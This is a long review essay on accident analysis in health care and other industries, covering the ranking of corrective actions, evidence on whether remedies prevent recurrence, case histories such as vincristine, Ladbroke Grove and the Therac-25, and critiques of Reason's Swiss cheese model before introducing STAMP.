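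The last item at this level, "tangible involvement by leadership", does not fit the criterion very well. One of the foundation's examples, buying needed equipment, can remove the need for vigilance. Another, talking to staff on safety rounds, still depends on a busy chief executive remembering to do it, just as a check depends on a nurse remembering.

The intermediate actions make errors less likely or easier to catch, but they still rely partly on people. They include extra staff when work peaks, quiet rooms for programming pumps, checklists, software changes, separate storage for look-alike drugs, and reading spoken orders back to the person who gave them. Simulation-based training also counts if staff repeat it periodically.

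The weaker actions are double checks, warnings, new policies and ordinary training. The *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, also lists further study as a weaker action.

Some of the boundaries between ratings are narrow. RCA2 classes two nurses calculating a dose independently as redundancy, which it rates as intermediate, and one nurse reviewing another's calculation as a double check, which it rates as weaker. The distinction is sensible because a reviewer who has already seen an answer is less likely to find a different one. The reason for ranking a computer alert about interacting drugs above an audible alarm is less clear.

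RCA2 tells teams to find at least one stronger or intermediate action in every review. *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016), from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, asks for one such action for each root cause. Both describe training and policies as often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone.

RCA2's minimum is easy to meet. On a generous reading, the hospital that Peerally and colleagues described would have met it after its first wrong-lens incident, because the hierarchy lists better documentation as an intermediate action, but a second incident still followed.

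### How far to trust the ranking

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that such rankings predict what will work in a hospital, partly because a category like training covers everything from a lecture to an immersive simulation for a whole team. They think it matters more whether the measure fits the hazard. If staff make an error because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may work better than changing the equipment. They add that rankings leave out whether managers and influential clinicians support a measure, though this often determines whether anyone carries it out.

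Liberati and colleagues applied the older NIOSH ranking to 42 measures that clinical teams had planned, and 35 came out as weak. The VA hierarchy would have rated some of them differently. It places standardising a process among the stronger actions instead of the weak ones, and moves reducing noise during important tasks from weak to intermediate. It also rates simulation above ordinary courses, which addresses part of their complaint about training. But two respected rankings that place the same measure at different levels can't both be reliable guides to its effect.

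The foundation defends the order of its levels by citing engineering principles that safety-critical industries have used for over 50 years, which is weaker support than a comparison of outcomes. Lan, Weatherby and colleagues (2025) report in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* that a Toronto hospital group used a similar ranking to raise the share of system-focused recommendations from 16 to 30 per cent. Preventable harm also fell, but the researchers could not attribute the fall to the ranking because the hospitals were making other changes at the same time.

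Some limited evidence even favours training over software changes. *The 'Double Helix' model of quality monitoring* describes a medical laboratory that tracked whether problems found by outside assessors came back. They did not recur after 95 per cent of 67 training measures, compared with five of seven software changes. Seven cases are too few to support a ranking, and staff may have chosen training for the easier problems. Faults found in an audit are also only an indirect measure of injuries to patients. The principle that equipment should not depend on memory is still good, but the exact order of the levels is a matter of judgement.

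### The case for the last barrier

A practical manager might favor fixing the last barrier because he can do it this week. The part missing at Atchison was a split ring, like those used for keys. A new one would have kept the bleach pipe locked that morning, and the driver would have had to look for another pipe. Such a repair should not wait until engineers have redesigned the unloading area. RCA2 likewise tells hospitals to make a situation safe without waiting for the formal review.

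Reforms further back in the causal chain are often harder to carry out. *Learning Platforms for Implementing Formative Interventions to Promote the Health and Safety* describes how researchers in Brazil found organisational causes of accidents at a meat-processing plant, but the company did not put their suggestions about those causes into practice. The researchers had the same difficulty with other companies. Recommendations can also be too vague to follow. "Improve the safety culture" may identify a real cause, but a manager can agree to it and do nothing. In *Experience feedback committees*, a study of hospital committees that analyse incidents, only 26 per cent of 206 corrective actions had a deadline.

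RCA2 recommends making each action specific enough to check. One named person, never a committee, should be responsible for the action and have the authority to carry it out by a set date. Each action also needs a measure. For a device that reminds staff to clean their hands, a process measure might be 95 per cent compliance in 100 observed encounters with patients, and an outcome measure might be a 20 per cent fall in infections that staff pass on. A chief executive who rejects an action should explain why in writing so that the team can devise a replacement. These rules make recommendations less vague, but they can't make an unwilling company change how it organises work.

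The last barrier also has a serious weakness, because people under pressure may bypass it. *Never events*, a 2021 report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), examined ten incidents of kinds that the National Health Service (NHS) officially considered wholly preventable. In one, a patient received an oral medicine through a vein. The oral syringe was a forcing function, designed not to fit the intravenous line, but somebody transferred the medicine to a syringe that did fit.

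HSIB concluded that none of the ten incidents had a strong barrier against it and recommended taking such events off the official list. It contrasted them with rarer events that have better barriers, such as falls from windows, which can be restricted so that they open only a little way. In 2018–19 the NHS recorded two falls from poorly restricted windows and 207 operations or procedures at the wrong site. The comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody counted how many opportunities there were for each.

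HSIB acknowledged that it had studied only the steps just before each event, where most of the existing barriers act, and that stronger barriers might be possible earlier. In another of the ten cases, a nurse connected a patient with chronic lung disease to an air outlet on the wall instead of the oxygen outlet beside it. A colleague noticed about an hour later. Labels and warnings would depend on the next nurse reading them. HSIB suggested finding ways to remove piped air from clinical areas, so that staff could not connect a patient to it by mistake.

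## What happened after the remedy: evidence on recurrence

A hospital that removed piped air from its wards could test the remedy by counting how often patients received air instead of oxygen before and after the change. Researchers have published very few such counts. Most researchers have instead graded investigators' recommendations and inferred from the grades how likely the accident was to happen again.

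### Three hundred analyses at one hospital

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied recommendations and repeat events at a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State. They read all 302 root cause analyses the hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008 on serious events it had to report to the state. A typical analysis team had six to eight members, met once or twice, and finished within 30 to 60 days.

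The teams proposed solutions in only 106 of the 302 cases. The study's results section gives a total of 499 solutions; the abstract gives 731, which appears to be a mistake because the published percentages fit only 499. Training was the most common solution, with 100 (20 per cent), followed by process changes with 98 (19.6 per cent) and policy reinforcement, which means reminding staff of an existing rule, with 76 (15.2 per cent). Changes to the physical environment accounted for 24 solutions and changes to computer systems for 23.

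After a surgical sponge was left inside a patient, the team wrote that its "counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". It named human error as a factor and proposed re-emphasising the policy at two staff meetings. In another case, two patients on a unit had the same surname and the wrong one was sent for a lung scan. Staff were reminded how to identify patients, but the two surnames presumably stayed next to each other on the list.

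The same kinds of event kept recurring. Over the eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases of an object left inside a patient, 13 errors in giving medication and nine operations or procedures at the wrong site. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that these events recurred because the solutions were poor.

They may be right, but their data can't establish it. They do not report which of the 25 retained objects led to a solution, what it was, or whether anyone carried it out. The last omission matters because hospitals implement between 45 and 70 per cent of recommended actions, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. They also do not compare the hospital with one that used stronger remedies. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 retained objects in eight years is roughly one in 11,000 operations. That rate might have been higher without the remedies, weak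 as they were.

### The same pattern elsewhere

There is much better evidence that investigators prefer weak remedies than there is about the consequences. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covers every root cause analysis of a sentinel event, the most serious category of harm, in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Using the VA's action hierarchy, an expert rated 8 per cent of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44 per cent as medium and 48 per cent as weak. The investigators made no strong recommendations in 165 of the 227 analyses.

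Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, noticed a similar tendency in Hong Kong's public hospitals. When a team had traced an incident to somebody's behaviour, it usually recommended discussing the case at a meeting or retraining the person. One patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, after what the report described as unclear communication among a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. Nobody recorded what had been unclear. The team recommended describing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

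Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, pooled these studies with others and extracted 4,579 recommendations. Of the 3,262 they could place in the action hierarchy, 6.8 per cent were strong and 65 per cent weak. Only 16 were forcing functions, while 1,257 were training. Another 656 were too vague to classify.

The pooled percentages are less precise than they look. A single Brazilian hospital supplied 1,326 of the recommendations, including 280 that consisted only of "provide counseling". The grading also depends on fine distinctions, such as counting an improvement to an existing policy as medium but a new policy as weak. Moving the 306 improved policies to weak would raise the weak share from 65 to 74 per cent. The strong share would be unchanged, and it is small in every version.

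Hospitals can shift the balance toward system-focused recommendations if they try, although the shift may not last. The Toronto group studied by Lan and colleagues used to spend five or ten minutes of a review meeting deciding what to do. It started setting aside half an hour, and asked teams to classify each recommendation as they wrote it. In a survey covering 24 reviews, teams had done so in only nine. The group's share of system-focused recommendations rose, but the statistical chart the researchers used to separate real change from ordinary fluctuation did not show a sustained shift.

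### Attempts to count what came back

None of the eleven studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed gave comprehensive figures on recurrence, although eight described preventing it as the purpose of a recommendation. In one of the studies, by Corwin and colleagues, managers at VA hospitals rated 277 actions taken after incidents in intensive care. They thought 84 per cent of the actions had made things better or much better, and none had made things worse. However, managers are likely to be lenient when they rate changes they have just paid for.

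The most favourable evidence also comes from the VA. Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti (2022), in *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?*, reviewed ten studies of outcomes there after staff made changes recommended by root cause analyses. All ten reported improvement, which counts against the claim that such investigations achieve nothing. But the studies were all retrospective and measured success in different ways, and hospitals tend to act after an unusually bad run, when results would probably have improved anyway. The absence of any failures among the ten also raises the possibility that unsuccessful projects went unreported.

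People who commission investigations are less positive. In *Investigating the investigations*, Brunton and Lawn (2026) interviewed 15 senior leaders in Australian public health care, who said that the same recommendations and types of incident recurred and that their organisations did not adequately monitor whether recommendations worked. In a Dutch survey cited in *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis*, most of the hospital executives responsible for safety said they saw sentinel events recur. These are impressions, and executives will more readily remember events that recurred.

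Even a hospital that counted its accidents carefully would struggle to tell whether a remedy had worked, because chance can make a useless remedy look good, as with the invented nurses, or a useful one look bad. The hospital in New York averaged about three retained objects a year. If a remedy halved that rate, about one year in five would still bring three or more, and managers might abandon the remedy. Reporting systems also pick up only a minority of incidents, as Lea and colleagues point out, so a hospital that persuades staff to report more can look as though it is becoming more dangerous.

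Case histories avoid some of these problems because they show in detail which remedy came first and how the next accident happened despite it. But they can't show how often remedies fail, because the cases are selected for failure. People tell the three that follow because the first remedy failed, and nobody writes a history of a loose microswitch that an engineer replaced and that never gave trouble again.

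### Vincristine

Vincristine, a drug for leukaemia and lymphoma, is meant to be injected into a vein. If it is injected into the fluid around the spine, it destroys nerve tissue and is nearly always fatal. Many of the same patients also need a different drug that does go into the spine, so doctors could have two similar syringes, either of which would fit the spinal needle. In a 2007 alert, the World Health Organization counted 55 reports worldwide since 1968 of vincristine being injected into the spine by mistake, and for much of that time the main defence was a warning on the label.

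In 2000 Britain's Department of Health published *An Organisation with a Memory*, a report on how the NHS learned from its failures. It counted at least 13 patients who had been killed or paralysed by misdirected spinal injections since 1985, and set a target of no more cases by the end of 2001. On 4 January 2001, at a hospital in Nottingham, a junior doctor injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, who was 18 and in remission from leukaemia. The more senior doctor supervising had joined the hospital only days earlier. Jowett died on 2 February.

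Brian Toft, who led the inquiry, looked beyond the two doctors and found that both drugs had been on the ward at the same time and that nothing about the syringe or the needle prevented the wrong connection. New national guidance restricted spinal chemotherapy to trained staff on a register and separated the two drugs in time and place. In 2008 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to stop supplying vincristine in syringes for adults and teenagers. Pharmacies were instead to dilute it in a small infusion bag, which looks nothing like a spinal injection and holds far more fluid than a doctor would inject into a spine.

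The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity that campaigned for the bags, has said it knows of no spinal injection of vincristine from one. This is encouraging, but not a measured rate. The 55 known cases in four decades are very few compared with the doses given, so most hospitals that relied on syringes and labels never had the accident either, and this was no evidence that the label worked. The better argument for the bag is that a doctor who misread the label, or didn't read it, would still have trouble giving the spinal injection.

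### Signal SN109

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains driver leaving Paddington station in London passed signal SN109 at red. His train collided almost head-on with an express at Ladbroke Grove, and 31 people died, including both drivers. He had qualified less than two weeks earlier. Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

Signal SN109 stood on a gantry over a complicated set of tracks. Its lights were in an unusual arrangement, overhead equipment for electric trains obstructed the view of it, and low sun could make a red signal hard to read. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that investigations of earlier incidents had tended to concentrate on the driver. Railtrack, the company that owned the track, had formed groups to discuss signals passed at red around Paddington, but it had not convened the committee whose job was to check whether drivers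 could see SN109 properly.

The train had a warning system, which sounded a horn as the driver approached a signal that was not green. If he did not acknowledge the horn, the brakes would come on. But the horn was the same for red as for yellow, and drivers on a busy line acknowledged it constantly. A driver who had misread the signal could cancel the warning and carry on.

Engineers already had a system that did not depend on the driver reading the signal correctly. Automatic train protection continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver fails to. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash had recommended it for the whole network, but British Rail and the government later judged it too expensive. The railway instead adopted the simpler Train Protection and Warning System, which stops a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The government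 had issued regulations requiring this system shortly before Ladbroke Grove, and the industry finished fitting it at the end of 2003.

Between 1989 and 1999, Britain had seven fatal collisions in which a train had passed a red signal. At that rate, there would have been about thirteen more over the next twenty years, but there were none. The industry's own model estimated the risk from such incidents in the later 2000s at about a tenth of its 2001 level.

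The new equipment accounts for only part of that improvement. Modern trains protect passengers better in a crash, and the number of red signals passed each year was already falling before the device was widespread, while companies were putting more effort into training and supervising drivers. Those efforts, of a kind that the action hierarchy ranks low, therefore deserve some of the credit. But trains still passed red signals a few hundred times a year after 2003, which suggests that attention to drivers could not have removed the risk on its own.

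### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat a tumour with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required a much more powerful beam, and a rotating turntable had to place a metal target and a filter in its path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a patient could receive roughly a hundred times the intended dose. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

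After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a microswitch that reported the turntable's position and redesigned that part of the machine. The company then claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. In December 1985, a machine in Yakima, Washington, that already had the modification overdosed another patient. AECL told the hospital that neither its machine nor an operator could have caused the injury.

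Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and both died. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. If she typed X for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to E for electrons within about eight seconds, part of the software missed the correction, and the machine fired the wrong beam for the position of the turntable. The speed she had gained through practice was part of the cause. AECL's immediate remedy was to have hospitals remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts underneath.

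In January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received a fatal overdose through a different fault, which taping the cursor key would not have fixed. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter returned to zero after 255, so every 256th pass went unchecked. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable out of place.

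The American and Canadian authorities had the machines withdrawn from routine use the following month. AECL eventually corrected the software and added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. Leveson and Turner knew of no overdoses after that.

The older Therac-20 had the same software fault that killed the patients in Tyler, but it also had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that did not rely on the computer. When operators triggered the fault, the machine blew a fuse. AECL left those protections off the Therac-25 because it trusted the software to do their job. The microswitch repair was a physical and apparently strong remedy, but it failed because the engineers had guessed at the cause and the patient still had no protection from any other fault.

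### When training and checklists worked

Measures that rely on people can work, and some of the best evidence comes from harms common enough to count. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported on 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff learned five steps for inserting a catheter into a large vein and used a checklist to make sure doctors followed them. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per thousand catheter-days within 18 months.

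Besides using a checklist, the Michigan units put the supplies for a clean catheter insertion on a single cart, gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, and regularly told staff their infection rates. The study had no control group. When English hospitals ran a similar programme, infections also fell in units that had not yet joined, so some of the improvement in Michigan may have been under way already.

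Surgical checklists have a more mixed record. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the World Health Organization's 19-item version in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists and found that deaths within 30 days had gone from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had a research team helping them. Those in Ontario were responding to a government requirement, which staff could meet by ticking boxes without stopping to listen.

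There is some evidence that team training works. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a VA programme that taught surgical teams to brief each other before operations and speak up about problems. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7 per cent in 34 that had not yet received it. The VA had not assigned the hospitals at random, but the gap suggests that training can have a substantial effect.

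These studies could find an effect because they measured infections and deaths after surgery, which happen far more often than a retained sponge or a spinal injection of vincristine. A hospital worried about sponges could also track a more frequent event, such as an incorrect sponge count at the end of an operation. The railway's experience suggests choosing the measure carefully. After it fitted the new equipment, the number of red signals passed fell much less than the estimated risk of a collision, because the equipment was designed to stop the train after the driver had made the mistake.

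## The Swiss cheese model: weaknesses that line up

The equipment Britain's railways finished fitting in 2003 added one more layer between a driver's mistake and a collision. The psychologist James Reason built the best-known systemic accident model around such layers. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard reaches a victim.

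A layer can be a piece of equipment, a person or a procedure. AHRQ's glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model* gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The layers that guard against it include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that someone signs the correct site when the surgeon first meets the patient, and a check of the records and the signed site in the operating room.

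Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the work, and they have almost immediate effects. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, writers of procedures and senior managers create, often years before an accident. They can make errors more likely or leave lasting gaps in defences. At Ladbroke Grove, the driver committed an active failure when he passed the red signal. The equipment obstructing his view of the signal was a latent condition that made the error more likely. The warning horn left a gap in a defence because it sounded the same for yellow and red.

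Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming no matter how many you swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He thought people could rarely foresee the exact form of an unsafe act but could find and correct latent conditions before anyone got hurt.

### From planes to cheese

Before the model used the image of Swiss cheese, Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, drew an accident as a path through five planes: decision makers, line management, preconditions such as skilled staff and reliable equipment, productive activities, and defences. The last plane stands for barriers, and the other four stand for parts of an organisation where trouble can start or spread. For example, a bad decision about money might lead to poor scheduling, then to time pressure, and then to an unsafe act.

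*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzée and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Reason kept revising it. A 1995 version ran from top to bottom, with separate paths for human errors and failed barriers, and double-headed arrows for feedback, but as far as Larouzée and Le Coze know, nobody adopted it.

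*Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) reproduces two drawings from Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. The detailed one shows a row of barriers above a triangle containing the organisation, the local workplace and unsafe acts. One path leads from the organisation through the workplace and an unsafe act to the barriers. Another skips the unsafe act, because a management decision can weaken a barrier directly. Hopkins gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples, since nothing their crews did contributed to either accident. The simpler drawing shows only a row of slices, with some holes labelled as active failures and others as latent conditions.

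Reason's drawing for doctors in 2000, the version that became famous, was simpler still. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigation bureau, had suggested Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason used it for readers who knew less about human factors than people in aviation did. The drawing's only labels are "hazards" at one end and "losses" at the other. The article's text still covers designers, managers and latent conditions, but anyone who sees only the picture has to guess what the holes are.

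### A classification of causes

Unlike these drawings, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000, gives investigators a list of things to look for. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. These levels are divided into narrower categories, usually 19 in all. Violations, for example, are either routine, meaning habitual and tolerated by supervisors, or exceptional, meaning out of character and not condoned by management.

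An analyst using HFACS on the Beech Baron accident could class the pilot's movement of the lever as a skill-based error, the reversed handles as part of the technological environment, and the decision to send him up so soon as unsafe supervision. Under Heinrich's scheme, the analyst would have recorded one unsafe act. Standard categories also let an organisation compare many accidents for patterns, which Peerally and colleagues wanted hospitals to do. But poor investigations make the totals unreliable. For example, if nobody asked who had approved the flight, the analyst would have nothing to enter under supervision.

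The four levels correspond closely to the first four planes of Reason's 1990 drawing, and HFACS has no level for defences. In *Safety*, Manno (2014), a US Air Force safety officer, credits the levels to Reason and describes each slice as an opportunity to stop an error. But an unsafe act is an error and can't also be a defence against one. People therefore use the same picture for both a set of barriers and a set of organisational levels. It makes sense to ask how often a hazard gets past a set of barriers, but not how often it gets past "unsafe supervision".

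### When barriers fail together

Suppose a hazard has to pass four barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000 (0.1⁴).

Now suppose that a shared condition, such as a badly understaffed shift, is present a tenth of the time, and that each barrier then fails half the time. For a barrier to fail one time in ten on average, it must fail one time in 18 when the condition is absent, because 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.1. If nothing else links the barriers, the chance that all four fail is

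0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × (1/18)⁴ ≈ 0.0063, or about 1 in 160.

Accidents are now more than 60 times as frequent, yet an inspector who tested each barrier separately over a long period would find the same failure rate as before. More than 99 per cent of the accidents happen while the shift is understaffed, which is a tenth of the time. Understaffing weakens the barriers together, which engineers call common-cause failure.

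| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent barriers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four barriers that share the condition | 1 in 160 |
| The same four and a fifth that shares it too | 1 in 320 |
| The same four, with the condition half as common | 1 in 320 |
| The same four and a fifth that the condition cannot affect | 1 in 1,600 |
| The same four, with the condition removed | 1 in 105,000 |

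A fifth independent barrier would cut accidents to a tenth of their current number, but one that shares the weakness would only halve them. Ten barriers that share the weakness would do about as well as four independent ones. Halving the number of understaffed shifts would also halve accidents, and ending understaffing would help far more. These figures are invented, and real barriers may be more or less closely linked, but before paying for another layer, a manager should ask what would make it fail and whether the same thing would disable the others.

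At Ladbroke Grove, a horn backed up the signal, but a driver who had misread the signal would also cancel the horn. In surgery, if someone labels a scan the wrong way round, the surgeon may mark the wrong side of the patient, and the team may then check the operation against that mark. Two safeguards built on the same AI model could similarly miss the same problems. Adding layers also has a drawback, which Reason warned about in 1990: elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it.

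Leveson has complained that the model assumes independent barriers. This is a fair criticism of the drawing, where each slice has its own holes and nothing connects them, and it partly applies to Reason's text. In 1990 he wrote that the likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of latent failures in a system. In the example, though, the average number of failed barriers is 0.4 whether or not they share a condition, yet the accident rates are very different. Reason observed in the same paper that one general fault, such as poor training, can produce many particular weaknesses, which is how barriers come to fail together, but he did not calculate the effect on the accident rate.

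Hopkins goes further, arguing that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, possibly for a small number of organisational reasons, rather than through wildly improbable coincidences. He acknowledges in a footnote that barriers are often not independent, but doesn't blame the model for this. I agree, but someone who learned about safety from the picture could easily assume that the barriers are independent.

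### What the holes are and why they line up

Some critics say the model is too vague to use. According to Larouzée and Le Coze, Shappell and Wiegmann are among those who complain that it does not show how to relate its slices and holes to a real workplace. In the 2002 edition of his handbook, Dekker objected that it does not explain how the organisational, local and individual causes are connected.

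Reason had raised the problem himself in 1990, when he compared latent failures to pathogens that live in the body until something triggers a disease. He admitted that the terms of this metaphor were "unacceptably vague", and thought the metaphor would be worthless if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. In his view, it needed a general set of indicators, like blood pressure readings for an organisation, and proof that these were associated with accidents across many kinds of system. He helped develop one such set for Tripod, a project funded by Shell. By 2006, however, he accepted that no crucial experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and said he had never intended it as a scientific model at that level.

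Larouzée and Le Coze see some value in the vagueness because it lets engineers, managers and regulators discuss the same picture, though they may not all see the same thing in it. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed the drawing without its labels to health professionals who used the model and asked them what its parts meant. About half thought the arrow led to an error, but it leads to an accident. Only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought mending a hole would make the system safer, but few said the same of adding a barrier.

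The criticism of vagueness applies to Reason's text as well as to the drawing. With hindsight, an investigator can draw almost any accident as a row of aligned holes, so the drawing is no evidence that those holes caused the accident. Reason's statistics give the model little support either. He cited 387 root causes that an American nuclear industry body had found in 180 events reported in 1983 and 1984, and concluded that at least 92 per cent were man-made but that operators had started only about 8 per cent. Like other such percentages, these are based on what investigators wrote down. The 8 per cent also matches the share that the body put down to not following procedures, a category that would leave out operators who misunderstood something.

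The criticism that the model treats failure as random is weaker. Perneger described the model's holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance, and Leveson has criticised the model on similar grounds. But Reason wrote in 2000 that mishaps were far from random, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He had thought so since the early 1970s, when he put a spoonful of cat food into his teapot while his hungry cat waited, and noticed that he had been doing two similar things at once.

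He did leave some room for chance, since nobody can predict every unsafe act, or a local trigger such as the unusual cold on the night before Challenger's launch. But the holes still have causes. The moving holes in the picture encourage the belief that they line up by luck, and a manager who believes this has no reason to look for a shared condition.

### Moving the blame upstairs

Looking for causes higher up in an organization can lead to blaming managers' errors instead of operators'. Reason's early text gave his critics good grounds for this objection. In 1990 he assumed that latent failures begin mainly with the errors of senior decision makers, and that people in higher positions have more opportunity to create them.

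On Wreathall's advice, Reason later wrote of latent "conditions" instead of "failures", because a decision can create a weakness without being an error. By 2000 he was saying that such decisions may be mistaken but need not be. He had already warned in 1997 that the search for causes remote from the accident might have gone too far. Young and colleagues, whose 2004 paper Larouzée and Le Coze quote, thought investigations based on the model could become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when ordinary human error was the main factor.

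Hopkins defends the model by saying that it insists on tracing all human errors back to organisational failures. That insistence worried Young and colleagues, because an investigator who has to find a management failing will find one.

He also argues that hindsight distorts judgement when it is used to assign blame but is useful for preventing accidents. Investigators do learn things from an accident that nobody knew before, but hindsight can lead to bad preventive advice as well as unfair blame. A manager may know of fifty weaknesses and have money to correct five. An investigator who starts from the accident sees only the weaknesses that lined up, and the next accident may involve some of the others.

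### Is it a row of dominoes?

The harshest criticism is that the model isn't systemic at all. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls it Heinrich's domino model with different graphics. As she describes the model, failures occur in a fixed order, each necessary and sufficient for the next, with human error at the centre and no apparent place for design errors. Others also group the two models together. For example, the 2025 article *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* calls both chain-of-event models.

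Much of Leveson's account does not match what Reason wrote. Reason said that each factor was necessary but not sufficient. As Hopkins points out, a falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas a hole in one slice does nothing to the next slice, which will normally stop the hazard. Leveson doubts that the picture can represent a combination of failures, but the picture does this by requiring a hole in every slice. She suggests that if the wings fell off an aircraft, the pilot would bear major responsibility under the model. But Reason listed design and construction deficiencies among the holes, and the detailed 1997 drawing includes a path that does not involve the crew.

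Leveson has also written that an operator's unsafe act is the final event in the model. Larouzée and Le Coze reply that the final event is the accident. Even if she meant the last step before the accident, she was wrong about the 1990 drawing, where defences come after the unsafe act. Her description fits HFACS better, because its sequence of levels ends with the unsafe act.

The criticism of linearity applies more strongly to the picture, in which the hazard moves in one direction through separate slices and nothing that happens at one slice can change another. Hopkins concedes that barriers sometimes depend on each other so much that when one fails, the rest fail too, and a row of dominoes illustrates that case better.

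Dekker similarly argued in a 2006 report that a static picture encourages people to think of a system as separate parts, so they improve the parts and neglect how they work together. Perneger's finding that most people wanted to mend a hole is consistent with this.

In a later book, *Safety Differently*, Dekker made a more philosophical case against the model, linking it to Newton and Descartes. He thought Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, had led people to expect causes to be as large as their effects, when small, ordinary events can add up to a disaster. He also thought Descartes's division between mind and matter had led people to treat human error as a complete explanation whenever no machine has failed.

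Hopkins has good answers to both. A light press on a trigger can kill someone without breaking Newton's law, which concerns only the forces between the finger and the trigger. Reason did look for material causes of error, so an investigator using his model could blame a badly lit dial.

Dekker also doubts the value of analysing past accidents, because nobody can know enough about a workplace to predict its future. Hopkins replies that prevention does not require prediction, only finding conditions without which the accident would not have happened and changing some of them. He says there are infinitely many such conditions, so he recommends concentrating on those that somebody can control, which is a sensible stopping rule.

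Larouzée and Le Coze argue that the model is systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including its senior decision makers. They add that critics attacked only the 2000 drawing and ignored the others, such as the 1995 version with its feedback arrows. This shows that Reason's view of accidents wasn't simple-minded, but it is a weaker defence of the model as people use it, because drawings that nobody took up can't have guided many investigations. They also point out that Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy whose clients included British Airways and British Petroleum. Rivals with their own methods, they note, have a commercial reason to call his obsolete, but that doesn't settle who is right.

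Whether Reason's model is systemic depends partly on what the word means. If it means looking for causes throughout an organisation, every version of the model qualifies, except perhaps the bare drawing. If it means explaining how the parts of a system act on one another, he offered much less. His 1990 paper includes feedback loops that carry reports of accidents, unsafe acts and latent failures back to managers, although he said organisations rarely had the loops for latent failures. Managers can learn about weaknesses through these loops, but the loops do not describe how people and machines respond to each other during the work.

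No component of the Therac-25 broke in Tyler when the operator corrected X to E too quickly for the software. Calling the fault a hole and classifying it as a design deficiency would be consistent with Reason's text, but it wouldn't help explain how the operator, the program and the turntable came to be in conflict. Leveson developed STAMP for this kind of problem.

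## STAMP: accidents as failures of control

Leveson first set out STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in full in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). The model treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as people, machines or rules keep its behaviour within certain limits, and an accident happens when those limits are missing or nothing enforces them. Broken parts and operators' slips still count as causes, but an investigator using STAMP also has to explain why the rest of the system could not cope with them.

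### When every part works

Investigators who use a chain-of-events model usually look for something that failed, but in some accidents nothing did. One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of water to the condenser that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the air.

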